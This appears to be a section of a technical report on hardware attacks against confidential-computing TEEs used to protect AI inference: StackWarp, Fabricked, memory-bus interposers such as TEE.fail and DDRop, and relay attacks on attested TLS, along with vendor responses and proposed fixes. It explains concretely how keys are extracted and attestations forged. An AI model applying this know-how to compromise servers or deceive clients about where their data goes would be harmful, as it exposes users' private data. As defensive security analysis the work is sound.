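The shared circuitry includes the stack engine, which helps track the stack pointer. This pointer marks the current end of the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps local variables and the addresses to return to when functions finish. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) searched the processor's control registers, including undocumented ones, and found a bit that affects the stack engine for both threads. By changing this bit at the right moment, the hypervisor can shift the CVM's stack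 pointer by a predictable amount. The CVM then reads the wrong variable or returns to the wrong place in the program.

A single error of this kind can reveal a cryptographic key. An RSA private key depends on two secret primes, $p$ and $q$, and their product $N = pq$ is public. To sign a message $m$, software usually does the calculation once modulo $p$ and once modulo $q$, which is faster, and then combines the results. If an error spoils only the half modulo $q$, the faulty signature $\sigma$ still satisfies $\sigma^e \equiv m$ modulo $p$, where $e$ is the public exponent, but not modulo $q$. Therefore

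$$\gcd(\sigma^e - m,\ N) = p$$

A greatest common divisor is quick to compute even for very large numbers, and anyone who knows $p$ can work out the private key. Zhang and colleagues recovered a 2,048-bit RSA key from one faulty signature. They also bypassed the password check of OpenSSH, a standard program for remote login, and gained administrator and kernel privileges inside a CVM. The attack worked on patched Zen 5 processors.

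*StackWarp* (2026), a press release from CISPA, the German research centre where the team works, advises operators to install AMD's updates. It also suggests temporarily disabling hyperthreading for CVMs with especially high integrity requirements. This leaves each core with one thread instead of two, which can reduce performance.

### Why attestation keys depend on the firmware version

Clients need some way to recognise a machine that lacks a fix. A version number in the attestation would not be enough if old, vulnerable firmware could simply report a newer number. This is why AMD mixes the firmware versions into the attestation key. In outline,

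$$K_v = F(s, v)$$

where $s$ is a secret seed inside the chip, $v$ stands for the firmware versions and $F$ is a one-way function. The earliest start-up code derives $K_v$ and is supposed to keep $s$ away from the firmware that runs later.

Suppose version 3 has a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the security processor. The attacker can steal $K_3$ and sign anything with it, but cannot calculate $K_4$, because that requires the seed. Once AMD has fixed the flaw in version 4, clients can refuse everything signed with older keys. A provider that goes back to version 3 to exploit the flaw cannot hide the downgrade.

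This also limits the damage from Fabricked. The attack puts a false measurement into the attestation, but it does not give an old machine the key of a newer version. A client that requires the fixed version will therefore reject an unpatched machine, even if its measurement looks correct.

The scheme fails if the seed leaks. In May 2026, researchers extracted it from AMD's Zen 3 EPYC Milan chips using the MilanLaunchy and BadFuse attacks. Anyone who has $s$ can calculate $K_v$ for every firmware version, including unreleased ones. They can then sign an attestation that lists the newest firmware, any measurement they choose, and debug mode as off. This works even if the newest firmware has no flaws and the CVM described in the attestation does not exist.

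Each chip has a different seed, so extracting one does not compromise the others. But one seed is enough to fool clients that don't check which chip signed the attestation. The attacker can extract it from a processor they bought, so guarding the servers in a cloud company's data centre does not prevent the extraction. The attacker still has to get the client's data sent to a machine they control, which is easy for a provider because it already directs its customers' traffic.

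### Is Intel TDX any safer?

The interconnect attacks do not carry over directly to Intel TDX. Intel does not use a separate security processor as its root of trust, and signed Intel modules and low-level code on the main cores check that the motherboard firmware has configured the machine correctly. XCA says this is why Staleus does not apply to TDX, but leaves open whether TDX has flaws similar to BreakFAST.

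The difference in published attacks may partly reflect how much outsiders can see. Schlüter and colleagues set out to examine both companies' chips but gave up on Intel because its checks are proprietary and undocumented. AMD has published the source code of some of its security firmware and start-up software, which the researchers used to find Fabricked. They mention a review by Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, that looked at malicious motherboard firmware on TDX and found no weakness. The reviewers also complained about missing specifications and source code.

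Software attacks have broken TDX in other ways. A later review of TDX 1.5 by Google and Intel found a flaw in the function that moves a running CVM between machines. A malicious host could turn a CVM that allowed migration into one that allowed debugging, then read its decrypted contents. As in the attacks on AMD, it could do this after the client had checked the attestation. Intel has fixed the flaw.

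Heckler, a 2024 attack described in SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks*, affected TDX as well as SEV-SNP. The hypervisor sent interrupts to the CVM at chosen moments, and the CVM's normal handling of them changed its data or control flow. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) also forged TDX attestations in *DDRop*, but they needed a device on the memory bus. Recent software attacks have completely broken AMD's protections more often than Intel's, but this is weak evidence that TDX has fewer undiscovered flaws.

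### What an update fixes, and who can tell

Firmware can stop Fabricked by having the security processor confirm that the routing rules are locked, or lock them itself, and then rebuild its map of memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum firmware version that a client should require in an attestation, for example 5 on Zen 5 and 28 on Zen 4. On Zen 3, the client also has to check for a separate mitigation bit.

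AMD similarly lets CVMs check for the fix to an earlier flaw in its microcode, the low-level code that controls the main cores. The processor did not verify signatures properly, so an administrator could load malicious microcode and compromise a CVM's memory. AMD says the attestation report shows whether the machine has the fix.

A security fix does not always raise every version number. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes flaws that could let someone with physical access run code on the security processor. The update for Zen 3 left the boot loader's version unchanged, so AMD tells clients to check a separate bit in the attestation. A client that compares only version numbers could fail to notice that the update is missing. The bit is also weaker evidence than a version built into the key, because whoever controls the firmware that writes the report could set the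 bit themselves.

Clients also have to learn that a fix matters. AMD must get updates to cloud companies before it publishes a flaw, or attackers could exploit machines that nobody has had time to patch. But in confidential computing, as Schlüter and colleagues point out, the cloud company may be the attacker. AMD released the Fabricked fixes in November and December 2025, and the researchers disclosed the attack in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. A malicious provider could have spent those months studying the update and attacking customers on machines without it. Clients would have been protected if they always required the newest firmware, but not if they waited for a public warning before raising their minimum version.

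A correct attestation check can go out of date. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) uses a mathematical model of AMD's protocols and finds that a provider could make a third party believe a CVM was on a machine with current firmware when it was not. It proposes small design changes that would let the third party detect when a CVM moves to a vulnerable machine.

Attestation can also help clients guard against StackWarp. Giersfeld and colleagues explain that it includes the CVM's policy, which states whether the CVM may run with multithreading. A client can therefore refuse CVMs that allow it, without trusting the operator's word that hyperthreading is off. Zhang and colleagues argue for a more lasting solution, in which microcode or new hardware prevents one thread from controlling the other's stack engine while a CVM is running.

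It is less clear whether updates can remove the underlying weakness in Infinity Fabric. Schlüter and colleagues could not determine why the network applies device rules to the security processor's memory requests. They say the fix might be simple or might require a new generation of processors, and that only someone with access to AMD's internal designs could tell. The researchers have so far found a different root cause for each attack in the family, so further attacks would not be surprising. Buying the newest chips did not help, since all four attacks worked on Zen 5.

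Fixing the leaked Milan seed requires new chips, because no update can replace a secret fused into a chip at manufacture. A client can refuse all attestations from Milan processors. If it has to accept them, it can accept only the identifiers of chips it has some other reason to trust.

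## What can someone with brief access to the server do?

Someone who can open a server for a few minutes can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket and use it to defeat the TEE. Researchers have used interposers to steal the key behind Intel's attestations, read the memory of a running CVM, and make a CVM with altered software pass for the genuine one. The parts for the newest interposer cost $159. These attacks require control of the host's software as well as physical access.

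Interposers work because the memory modules sit outside the processor package, so everything the processor stores in them crosses a set of wires called the memory bus. A passive interposer only records this traffic, and it exploits deterministic memory encryption by recognising repeated values. An active interposer changes the traffic, exploiting the lack of any check that memory returns the latest value.

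### How the equipment became cheap

Companies that rely on TEEs have often argued that bus attacks need a laboratory and expensive equipment. Chuang and colleagues trace the usual cost estimate of about $170,000 to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019). That paper introduced Membuster, an attack on an Intel SGX machine with DDR4 memory, the predecessor of the DDR5 memory in current servers.

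The estimate was always misleading. It was the purchase price of one commercial analyser, and Lee and colleagues also listed two others that an attacker could rent for $6,500 and $8,000 a month. The extra money mostly bought recording time. The memory in their example sends about 4.47 GiB of commands and addresses per second, so even the expensive model, with 64 GiB of storage, would fill up in

$$\frac{64}{4.47} \approx 14 \text{ seconds}$$

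unless the attacker added disks.

Membuster read only memory addresses. Client SGX's write counters made the ciphertext useless to an observer, but the processor has to send addresses unencrypted because ordinary memory modules can't decrypt them. The addresses alone revealed most of the sensitive data in a single run of the spell checker Hunspell and of Memcached, a program that stores data for quick retrieval. Looking up a token in a tokeniser leaks information in much the same way as looking up a word in a spell checker's dictionary. Partitioning the processor's caches doesn't prevent this attack, because the attack collects the addresses outside the chip.

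BadRAM, from 2024, cost far less and did not need an interposer. Every memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the computer. BadRAM makes the reported size larger than the real one. Two addresses, called aliases, can then lead to the same memory, so the attacker can change a CVM's data through the address that isn't protected. The attack needs one-time access to the memory module, and *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) puts its total cost at about $10. The attack broke SEV-SNP's attestation. Intel's server chips already checked for aliases at start-up, and AMD added a similar check in response.

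Battering RAM, which researchers disclosed in autumn 2025, gets around these checks with an active interposer that behaves normally while the server starts and creates aliases only afterwards. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the researchers work, says the interposer cost less than 50 euros. Intel acknowledges that the attack gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the weakness.

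WireTap, which appeared at about the same time, used a passive interposer to extract an attestation key from an SGX machine. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and used parts readily available second-hand. Both WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4. TEE.fail showed in October 2025 that servers with newer, faster memory were also vulnerable, and DDRop followed in September 2026.

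| Attack | Target | Type | Equipment cost | Physical access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster (2019) | Client SGX, DDR4 | Passive | $170,000 to buy one analyser; others from $6,500 a month | Interposer fitted before start-up, analyser connected while the victim runs | Memory addresses, which revealed data from two programs |
| BadRAM (2024) | SEV-SNP | Active, without an interposer | About $10 | One-time access to a memory module | Broken attestation |
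| WireTap (2025) | Server SGX, DDR4 | Passive | Under $1,000 | Interposer and analyser connected to the server | Stolen attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Server SGX and SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Active | Under €50 | Brief access to fit an interposer | Reading and writing of SGX memory; AMD's BadRAM fix bypassed |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Passive | Under $1,000 | Interposer and analyser connected to the server | Stolen Intel attestation key; signing keys stolen from an AMD CVM |
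| DDRop (2026) | Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Active | $159 in parts | One brief visit to fit an interposer | On TDX, reading of a victim's memory and forged measurements |

The cheapest attack in the table is also one of the oldest, so the price has not fallen steadily. The bigger change is in which hardware can be attacked on a small budget. BadRAM stopped working once AMD added a check. Battering RAM bypasses that check but does not work on DDR5 memory, while TEE.fail and DDRop work on current servers.

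None of these prices includes a server, and DDRop's $159, which De Meulemeester and colleagues calculated for a batch of ten, also excludes research, development and assembly labour. But the DDRop team has published its designs and firmware, and the Battering RAM team has released what others need to build its interposer, so later attackers can skip most of the research. At these prices, equipment is no longer a serious obstacle for any attacker who can reach the server.

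### How repeated ciphertexts reveal a signing key

TEE.fail recovers a private key without decrypting memory. It uses repeated ciphertexts to work out a secret number that a program uses while signing a message, and then calculates the key from that number.

The signatures in question follow ECDSA, a widely used standard based on elliptic curves. The signer has a permanent private key $d$ and chooses a new random number $k$ for each signature. It multiplies a fixed point on the curve by $k$ and derives a number $r$ from the result. It then calculates

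$$s = k^{-1}(h + r d) \bmod n$$

where $h$ is a hash of the message and $n$ is a fixed public number. The inverse $k^{-1}$ is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by $k$ and divided by $n$. The signature consists of $r$ and $s$. Anyone who has the message and the signature knows every value in the equation except $k$ and $d$, and one equation is not enough to find two unknowns. If $k$ leaks, though, the equation can be rearranged to give the private key:

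$$d = r^{-1}(s k - h) \bmod n$$

Take a toy case with $n = 23$, $r = 5$, $h = 10$ and $s = 21$, and suppose an attacker learns that $k = 7$. The inverse of 5 is 14, because $5 \times 14 = 70$, which is one more than $3 \times 23$. Then

$$d = 14 \times (21 \times 7 - 10) \bmod 23 = 14 \times 137 \bmod 23 = 9$$

The attacker can now sign any message as the owner of the key. Real values of $n$ are typically about 256 bits long, so guessing $k$ is hopeless.

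The leak comes from how software multiplies the point by $k$. To save time, it first fills a table with small multiples of the point. It then reads $k$ a few bits at a time and fetches the matching entry for each group. In the toy case, suppose the software reads two bits at a time, so the table holds 0, 1, 2 and 3 times the point. The number 7 is 0111 in binary, which splits into 01 and 11. The software fetches entry 1, multiplies it by 4 to make room for the next two bits, and adds entry 3. Since $4 \times 1 + 3 = 7$, anyone who knows which entries the software fetched can work out $k$.

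The table's entries are encrypted in memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so Chuang and colleagues could build a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts. When the software fetched an entry, they matched its ciphertext against the dictionary and learned a few more bits of $k$. They needed to observe only one signature.

Getting the right data onto the wires took more work. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to run SGX or TDX, and the researchers could observe only one memory channel. They worked out which physical addresses used that channel and modified the host's operating system to place the relevant data there. They also forced the data out of the processor's caches, because data that stays in a cache doesn't cross the bus, and used page faults to synchronise the enclave with their recording equipment.

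The attack also worked on AMD's Zen 5 processors with Ciphertext Hiding enabled, because that feature does not cover the memory bus. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, even though its ECDSA code was constant-time. Such code still selects a value that depends on $k$, so the value's ciphertext also depends on $k$. AMD's usual advice to write constant-time code is therefore not enough against this attack.

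An inference server that uses ECDSA to authenticate its encrypted connections could lose its signing key in the same way, and the attacker could then impersonate the server to the doctor's application. Chuang and colleagues did not try this on an AI service. A passive interposer would probably be much less useful for reading the patient's history directly, because the dictionary method suits data with few possible values, and ordinary text rarely repeats a whole encrypted block at the same address.

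### Why one stolen Intel key is enough

On Intel machines, the researchers used this method to extract the Provisioning Certification Key, which vouches for a platform's attestation keys. The key was vulnerable because an enclave uses it, and enclaves store their data in main memory. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) treats extraction of the attestation key itself as a risk for SGX and TDX, where the key is in main memory. AMD signs attestations in the security processor instead. On AMD, TEE.fail stole keys from software inside the CVM, not the chip's attestation key.

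Chuang and colleagues could use the Provisioning Certification Key to certify their own attestation keys, then sign a report with any measurement on any computer, even one with no TEE. The forged report passes when a client checks the chain of signatures up to Intel's root certificate.

The stolen key belonged to a machine that Intel's verification system rated "UpToDate", its best status. The attack is therefore harder to reject than one that depends on old firmware, because clients have no newer, safe version to require. Sakurai notes that attestation keys change after a firmware update, but an attacker who still has the machine could extract the new key, because the update would not change the memory encryption. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not alter the encryption engine through microcode.

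The attacker does not need to visit the provider's data centre either. They can buy a server with a suitable processor, extract its key at home and use the key to vouch for other machines. WireTap and Battering RAM made this possible with older DDR4 servers, and a month later TEE.fail did the same with much newer Intel hardware. Intel's announcement on TEE.fail lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. The leaked seed in AMD's older Milan chips allows a similar attack.

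False machines made with the stolen key all appear to be the same processor, because the key's certificate contains an identifier for the chip it came from. Intel could revoke that chip's certificate if it found out about the theft, but Sakurai points out that somebody must first report the compromised machine, and the vendor may then take time to act. A client could also refuse chips it doesn't recognise, but normal attestation does not require it to keep a list of known chips.

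Chuang and colleagues tested the forged attestations on real software. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system, uses TDX to keep its operators from seeing users' transactions early, and handles millions of dollars a month. A malicious operator could extract its secret settings and trade ahead of users without being detected. The researchers also attacked dstack, a toolkit for running ordinary applications in TDX. One of the applications, a front end for a language model, passed both Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation checks while running with no TEE protection, using an NVIDIA attestation borrowed from another computer.

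The researchers could sometimes obtain secrets without the attestation key. Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, encrypts its contracts with a single master key that every validating computer stores in an SGX enclave. The researchers used the interposer to extract one computer's private key, then used it to obtain the master key. Any service that gives the same long-lived secret to many TEEs faces a similar risk, because an attacker needs to break only the least protected one.

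### When a write never arrives

DDRop, the newest attack, exploits the lack of freshness protection by discarding writes to memory. The old ciphertext stays in place, and the processor later decrypts it correctly and treats the result as current.

De Meulemeester and colleagues do this using DDR5's existing error checking. A memory module checks each command for transmission errors, ignores any command that fails the check, and alerts the processor. The researchers introduce an error into the write command and suppress the alert, so the module ignores the write and the processor receives no warning.

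*SecDDR* (2022) had already described how an attacker could leave stale data in memory by manipulating command and address signals, and noted that newer products either lacked replay protection or offered it for only a small part of memory. The security company Fortanix also told Intel about a potential attack using a replay-capable interposer before DDRop became public. But according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop's researchers say it is the first active interposer attack on DDR5, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading data from it.

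On TDX, the attack starts with the tables that translate a CVM's addresses into physical ones. Intel's trusted module encrypts these tables and keeps them out of the hypervisor's control. When the hypervisor allocates memory for a new table, the module first fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps data that the attacker left there earlier. That data decrypts into entries the attacker chose. This step works every time. The attacker's CVM can then map its addresses to any physical memory in the server, including memory that belongs to other CVMs or to Intel's module.

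De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways.

An attacker can read a victim CVM's memory by corrupting the record that says whether the CVM is in debug mode. The attacker does not have the key to this record, so each try has a 50% chance of setting the debug bit, as in the Fabricked attack on AMD. After reading the memory, the hypervisor restores the record's original ciphertext, and the victim keeps running with its attestation unchanged. The attack works only in TDX's default mode, called logical integrity. The optional cryptographic integrity mode detects tampering by someone with a different key, which prevents the attack.

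**Forging a measurement.** The attacker starts a CVM with any software and changes its measurement to that of the genuine software. The record containing the measurement is encrypted with the key of the attacker's own CVM, so the attacker can write an exact value. Intel's module then issues a valid attestation with the false measurement. This works in both modes, because cryptographic integrity does not stop tampering under the same key.

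The forgery is the more serious result for someone deciding whether to trust an AI service. A provider could use it, as it could use Fabricked, to make a server that saves every prompt look like the published version. Turning on cryptographic integrity would protect a CVM running the published version from the debug attack, but it would not help the doctor check whether the CVM at the other end is running that version.

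DDRop's results on AMD are weaker. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that it can interfere with protected CVMs on SEV-SNP and make them continue with old data. The attack uses functions that the hypervisor needs to move protected memory, so it does not depend on a bug in the victim's software. But the researchers claim forged attestations only for TDX. BadRAM and Battering RAM remain stronger evidence that physical attacks can defeat AMD's attestation, though AMD has since fixed BadRAM, and Battering RAM works only on DDR4.

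### What the attacker needs besides a screwdriver

Control of the host matters because the interposer can read or change memory traffic but cannot interpret it. In TEE.fail, modified host software puts the secret where the equipment can capture it. In DDRop, the hypervisor allocates the tables, signals the interposer's controller when to act, and reads the victim's memory afterwards. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires compromising the operating system's kernel. Membuster's more effective techniques also needed a modified SGX driver.

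This sharply separates the attackers described at the start of the report. A remote criminal who has taken over the hypervisor still cannot touch the memory modules. A technician can touch them but may not control the hypervisor, and would then need stolen credentials or an accomplice. A provider that runs its service on its own servers has both physical access and control of the hypervisor.

How long an attacker needs access also depends on the type of attack. DDRop runs at the memory's full speed, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say that someone can install it in minutes and then carry out the rest of the attack in software. Earlier DDR5 interposers are easier to notice because they needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory bus so that second-hand analysers could keep up. TEE.fail is therefore a poor fit for a technician hiding a device in somebody else's data centre, though conspicuous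 equipment hardly matters to an attacker who extracts a key from their own server.

To fit either device, someone has to switch off the server and remove a memory module. That ends every CVM running on it, and a well-run data centre should notice an unplanned shutdown. A remote client sees only a lost connection. When it reconnects, it receives a new attestation, which covers the software and settings at startup but not what is in the memory sockets. The operator's alarms can therefore catch a rogue technician, but they don't protect customers from the operator.

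An attacker may not need to visit the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that someone could plant interposers or swap in modified modules while the hardware is in transit, or that a government could compel access to a server. They demonstrated neither route, but both are plausible for a state, which could spend far more than $159 and might also be able to order the provider to help with the software.

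### Out of scope for whom?

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the attacks work. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption does not protect against such attacks, as it had said in 2021, and that it did not plan to assign a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw. It repeated that position in its announcement on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

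In practice, AMD and Intel have been somewhat flexible about this boundary. AMD added a start-up check after BadRAM, even though that attack involved physical access to a memory module. Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. Existing hardware allowed both defences, but stopping TEE.fail would require different memory encryption, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

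The researchers answer that many services use TEEs in ways the chip makers never promised to support. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications adopt them so that users don't have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine anywhere, provided its attestation is valid. A threat model that excludes physical attacks leaves out the main attacker on such a network, since the person with the strongest motive to cheat may have the server at home.

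The chip makers published the limits of their protections years before these attacks, and a cloud customer who mainly fears remote criminals still gets the protection Intel and AMD offer. But the hardware doesn't support the promise that "even the operator can't read your data" when the operator has physical access to the servers. A service that makes this promise needs something besides the TEE to back it up.

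One option is to have the hardware hosted by a company that has no reason to cheat. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes a way to check private software inside TEEs, recommends such a neutral host. It suggests large cloud companies because they tightly control access to their data centres and often keep the locations secret. An AI company that owns its servers could fit an interposer itself, but one that rents CVMs from a separate cloud provider would need help from that provider or from a corrupt employee there.

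## Does a valid attestation show which machine holds the data?

A valid attestation shows that a genuine TEE with certain code exists somewhere, but does not by itself show that the client is sending its data to that TEE. In a relay attack, a client checks the attestation of a genuine machine but sends its data to another one. Researchers found this weakness in several confidential computing products in 2025 and 2026. A similar weakness exists between a CVM and its GPU, because a dishonest operator can use the attestation of a GPU in another computer.

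### Attestation inside a TLS connection

Clients usually reach an online service through TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, which Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposed Solution in Post-handshake Attestation*, lays out message by message. In outline:

1. The client sends a random number, called a nonce, and a value $g^x$ that it calculates from a secret $x$.
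2. The server replies with $g^y$, from its own secret $y$. Both sides can now calculate $g^{xy}$, which an eavesdropper cannot, and they use it to derive temporary keys for the rest of the handshake.
3. The server sends a certificate containing its public key, and signs the messages so far with the matching private key.
4. Each side sends a "Finished" message to confirm that both saw the same exchange.
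5. Both sides derive the application keys, which encrypt the actual data.

Until the third step, the client does not know whose $g^y$ it received. An ordinary certificate then ties the server to a domain name but contains no information about the software on it. Attested TLS adds an attestation, which the server can sign before, during or after the handshake. Several products use intra-handshake attestation, in which the server signs during the handshake.

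Now suppose the TEE puts only the nonce from the doctor's application in the 64-byte field it can fill in. The application tries to contact the TEE, but an ordinary server answers. That server opens its own connection to a genuine TEE and passes on the nonce. The TEE returns a signed attestation containing the nonce, and the ordinary server forwards it to the application. The signature, measurement and nonce are all correct, so the application encrypts the patient's history with keys it shares with the ordinary server.

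The attacker needed only a genuine TEE that answers requests and a position between the application and that TEE, both of which a provider always has. The attacker did not have to steal or forge anything.

Including a hash of the server's public key in the attestation makes the relay harder, because the ordinary server then has to sign the handshake with a private key that should exist only inside the TEE. If that key leaks, the relay works again, because the attacker can get a fresh attestation from the genuine TEE and sign the handshake with the leaked key.

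### Seven bindings, none of them sufficient

*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) analyses seven ways of binding an attestation to a connection. Each uses a different combination of four values: the client's TLS nonce, a separate nonce for the attestation, the server's public key, and the "early exporter", which both sides calculate from the client's first message.

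*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists the systems that use each one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises TLS.

| Values in the attestation | Systems that used them |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, originally |
| Client's attestation nonce | None listed |
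| Early exporter | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium, Meta's updated specification |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF proposal for attested TLS |

Private Processing is Meta's confidential AI service for WhatsApp, Contrast is software for running containers in CVMs, and Cocos AI is a platform that lets several parties compute on their combined data.

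The researchers modelled each binding in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks. The model treats the cryptography as sound and gives the attacker control of the network. The researchers also let the attacker learn the private key with which the server signs the handshake. They then tested whether a client and a TEE that handle the same attestation must also share the same connection. For an attestation $a$ and connection secrets $s$ and $s'$, the requirement is

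$$\text{Client}(a, s) \wedge \text{Server}(a, s') \Rightarrow s = s'$$

A relay involves two connections with different secrets, so it violates this condition. The researchers tested three versions of the condition, in which the secret was $g^{xy}$, the client's handshake key or the client's application key. Satisfying the last version guarantees the other two. Sardar and colleagues report formal proofs that all seven bindings are insecure. The analysis covers handshakes in which only the server authenticates itself, and excludes connections that start from a key the two sides already share.

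None of the seven bindings includes a secret specific to the connection. An attacker can forward a nonce, and the early exporter depends only on the client's first message, which is sent before the server contributes anything. The server's public key is the same in every connection that uses it.

An attestation sent during the handshake probably cannot satisfy the strictest version. The application key depends on every message up to the server's "Finished", including the one that carries the attestation, so the TEE would need the key before the key could exist. In March 2026, Sardar asked the IETF's cryptography group whether a binding to the handshake key would be enough. By July, Sardar and colleagues had concluded it would not, because the client has not yet authenticated the server when that key comes into use. This disagreement matters less than the missing secret, because even a binding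 to $g^{xy}$ would stop the simple relay against the doctor's application, where the server in the middle shares a different secret with each side.

### How much does the attacker need?

For the systems that include the public key, the attack depends on a leaked private key. Sardar and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. An outside party may supply the key to the TEE at runtime and keep a copy, software inside the TEE may have a flaw, or the key may be predictable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for example, had a fault that let an instruction for generating random numbers return insufficiently random values while signalling success. The researchers do not claim that this fault exposed any server's TLS key.

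OffSeq's vulnerability database summary, *CVE-2026-33697*, describes the attack as requiring physical access or advanced side-channel or transient-execution attacks. The researchers emphasise that it works without physical access. These accounts are compatible, since a hostile host can exploit many side channels in software. Physical access also helps, and TEE.fail used it to steal signing keys from an AMD CVM.

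A thief with a server's private key can impersonate the server in ordinary TLS too, so how much the relay adds depends on how long the server keeps the key. If the server creates a new key for every connection, the thief has to extract it while the connection is being set up, and anyone who can do that could probably take the prompt directly. If the server keeps the key for days, one theft lets the attacker use another machine to intercept traffic until the key changes, even after removing any equipment from the server. Attestation with these bindings does not reveal that substitution, although it was supposed to.

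OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) explains that Contrast accepted a valid report from any machine with the expected firmware and measurements. An attacker needed to intercept the network traffic and to forge reports or extract secrets from "any single TEE machine under their physical control", which did not have to be the victim's server.

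The researchers call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, comparing the severity score of CVE-2026-33697, 7.5 out of 10, with 5.9 for Fabricked and 5.3 for BadRAM. The scores are poor evidence for that ranking. TEE.fail has no score because the chip makers treat physical attacks as out of scope, and Fabricked forges an attestation, which defeats any binding. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) shows that the 7.5 score is already based on a complex attack that requires local access.

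The draft counts 14 published advisories, but three are the same Cocos AI flaw listed in three databases, and the title of another, "Generated policies don't detect all image substitutions", suggests a different kind of problem. Others are implementation errors. For example, one version of Cocos AI could accept an AMD attestation whose binding field was empty, in which case the choice of binding made no difference.

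### How the vendors responded

CVE-2026-33697 covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The researchers first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025, and the CVE followed in March 2026. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* discusses the design's limitations and the company's plans to replace it. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) reproduces the vulnerability record, which lists no complete workaround, only measures that reduce the risk, such as updating firmware and checking every available field in the attestation.

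In July 2026, the Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its vulnerable code, and the main IETF proposal was withdrawn a day later. Privasys, another vendor, abandoned intra-handshake attestation in September. In their September draft, the researchers still described Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. The Contrast advisory, added to OffSeq's database on September 27, limits the problem to versions before 1.16.0, so its developer, Edgeless Systems, appears to have addressed it.

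The draft's disclosure timeline contains no acknowledgement from Meta, but Meta's updated specification adds the server's public key, which should block the relay attack that needs no stolen key. In the talk *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar notes that the security company Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system extensively and did not find these attacks. A reviewer who reads code for mistakes can easily miss a relay attack, because every component works as designed.

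Van Lare (2026), writing for the confidential computing company Anjuna, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the research broke only one way of connecting attestation to a network session, not the hardware's root of trust. Van Lare is promoting Anjuna's own design, but the distinction is correct. Changing the protocol can stop a relay but can't protect against a stolen attestation key.

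### Tying the attestation to the connection and the machine

The fix that Sardar proposes moves the attestation to after the handshake. The client sends a new nonce $n$ over the finished connection. The TEE calculates a value $E$ from the connection's secrets and the nonce, using a standard TLS function called an exporter, and asks the chip to sign

$$\text{field} = \text{Hash}(\text{public key} \parallel E)$$

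The client calculates $E$ from its own side of the connection and compares it with the TEE's $E$. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the TEE, with different secrets, so the two values do not match. A stolen handshake key no longer helps, because the two connections still have different secrets. The attacker would need the secrets of the live connection or the ability to forge the attestation.

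The client must not send the patient's history before this check succeeds. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes client software that enforces the wait. The software lets the first message through and holds back everything else while the server attests the $g^y$ used in that connection. If the check fails, the software discards the waiting data. An attacker with a stolen signing key would still have to get the TEE to attest the attacker's own $g^y$, which the genuine software should refuse to do. The attestation runs in parallel with the handshake, so this design may also add less delay than a separate exchange afterwards.

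A correct binding proves that the client is connected to a genuine TEE, but that TEE may be on a different server from the one the client wanted. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) calls sending the client to the wrong server a diversion attack. The paper found it in designs such as Intel's RA-TLS that send the attestation in place of an ordinary certificate, and so lose the usual check of the server's identity. Diversion matters because the attacker may already have fitted an interposer to the other server.

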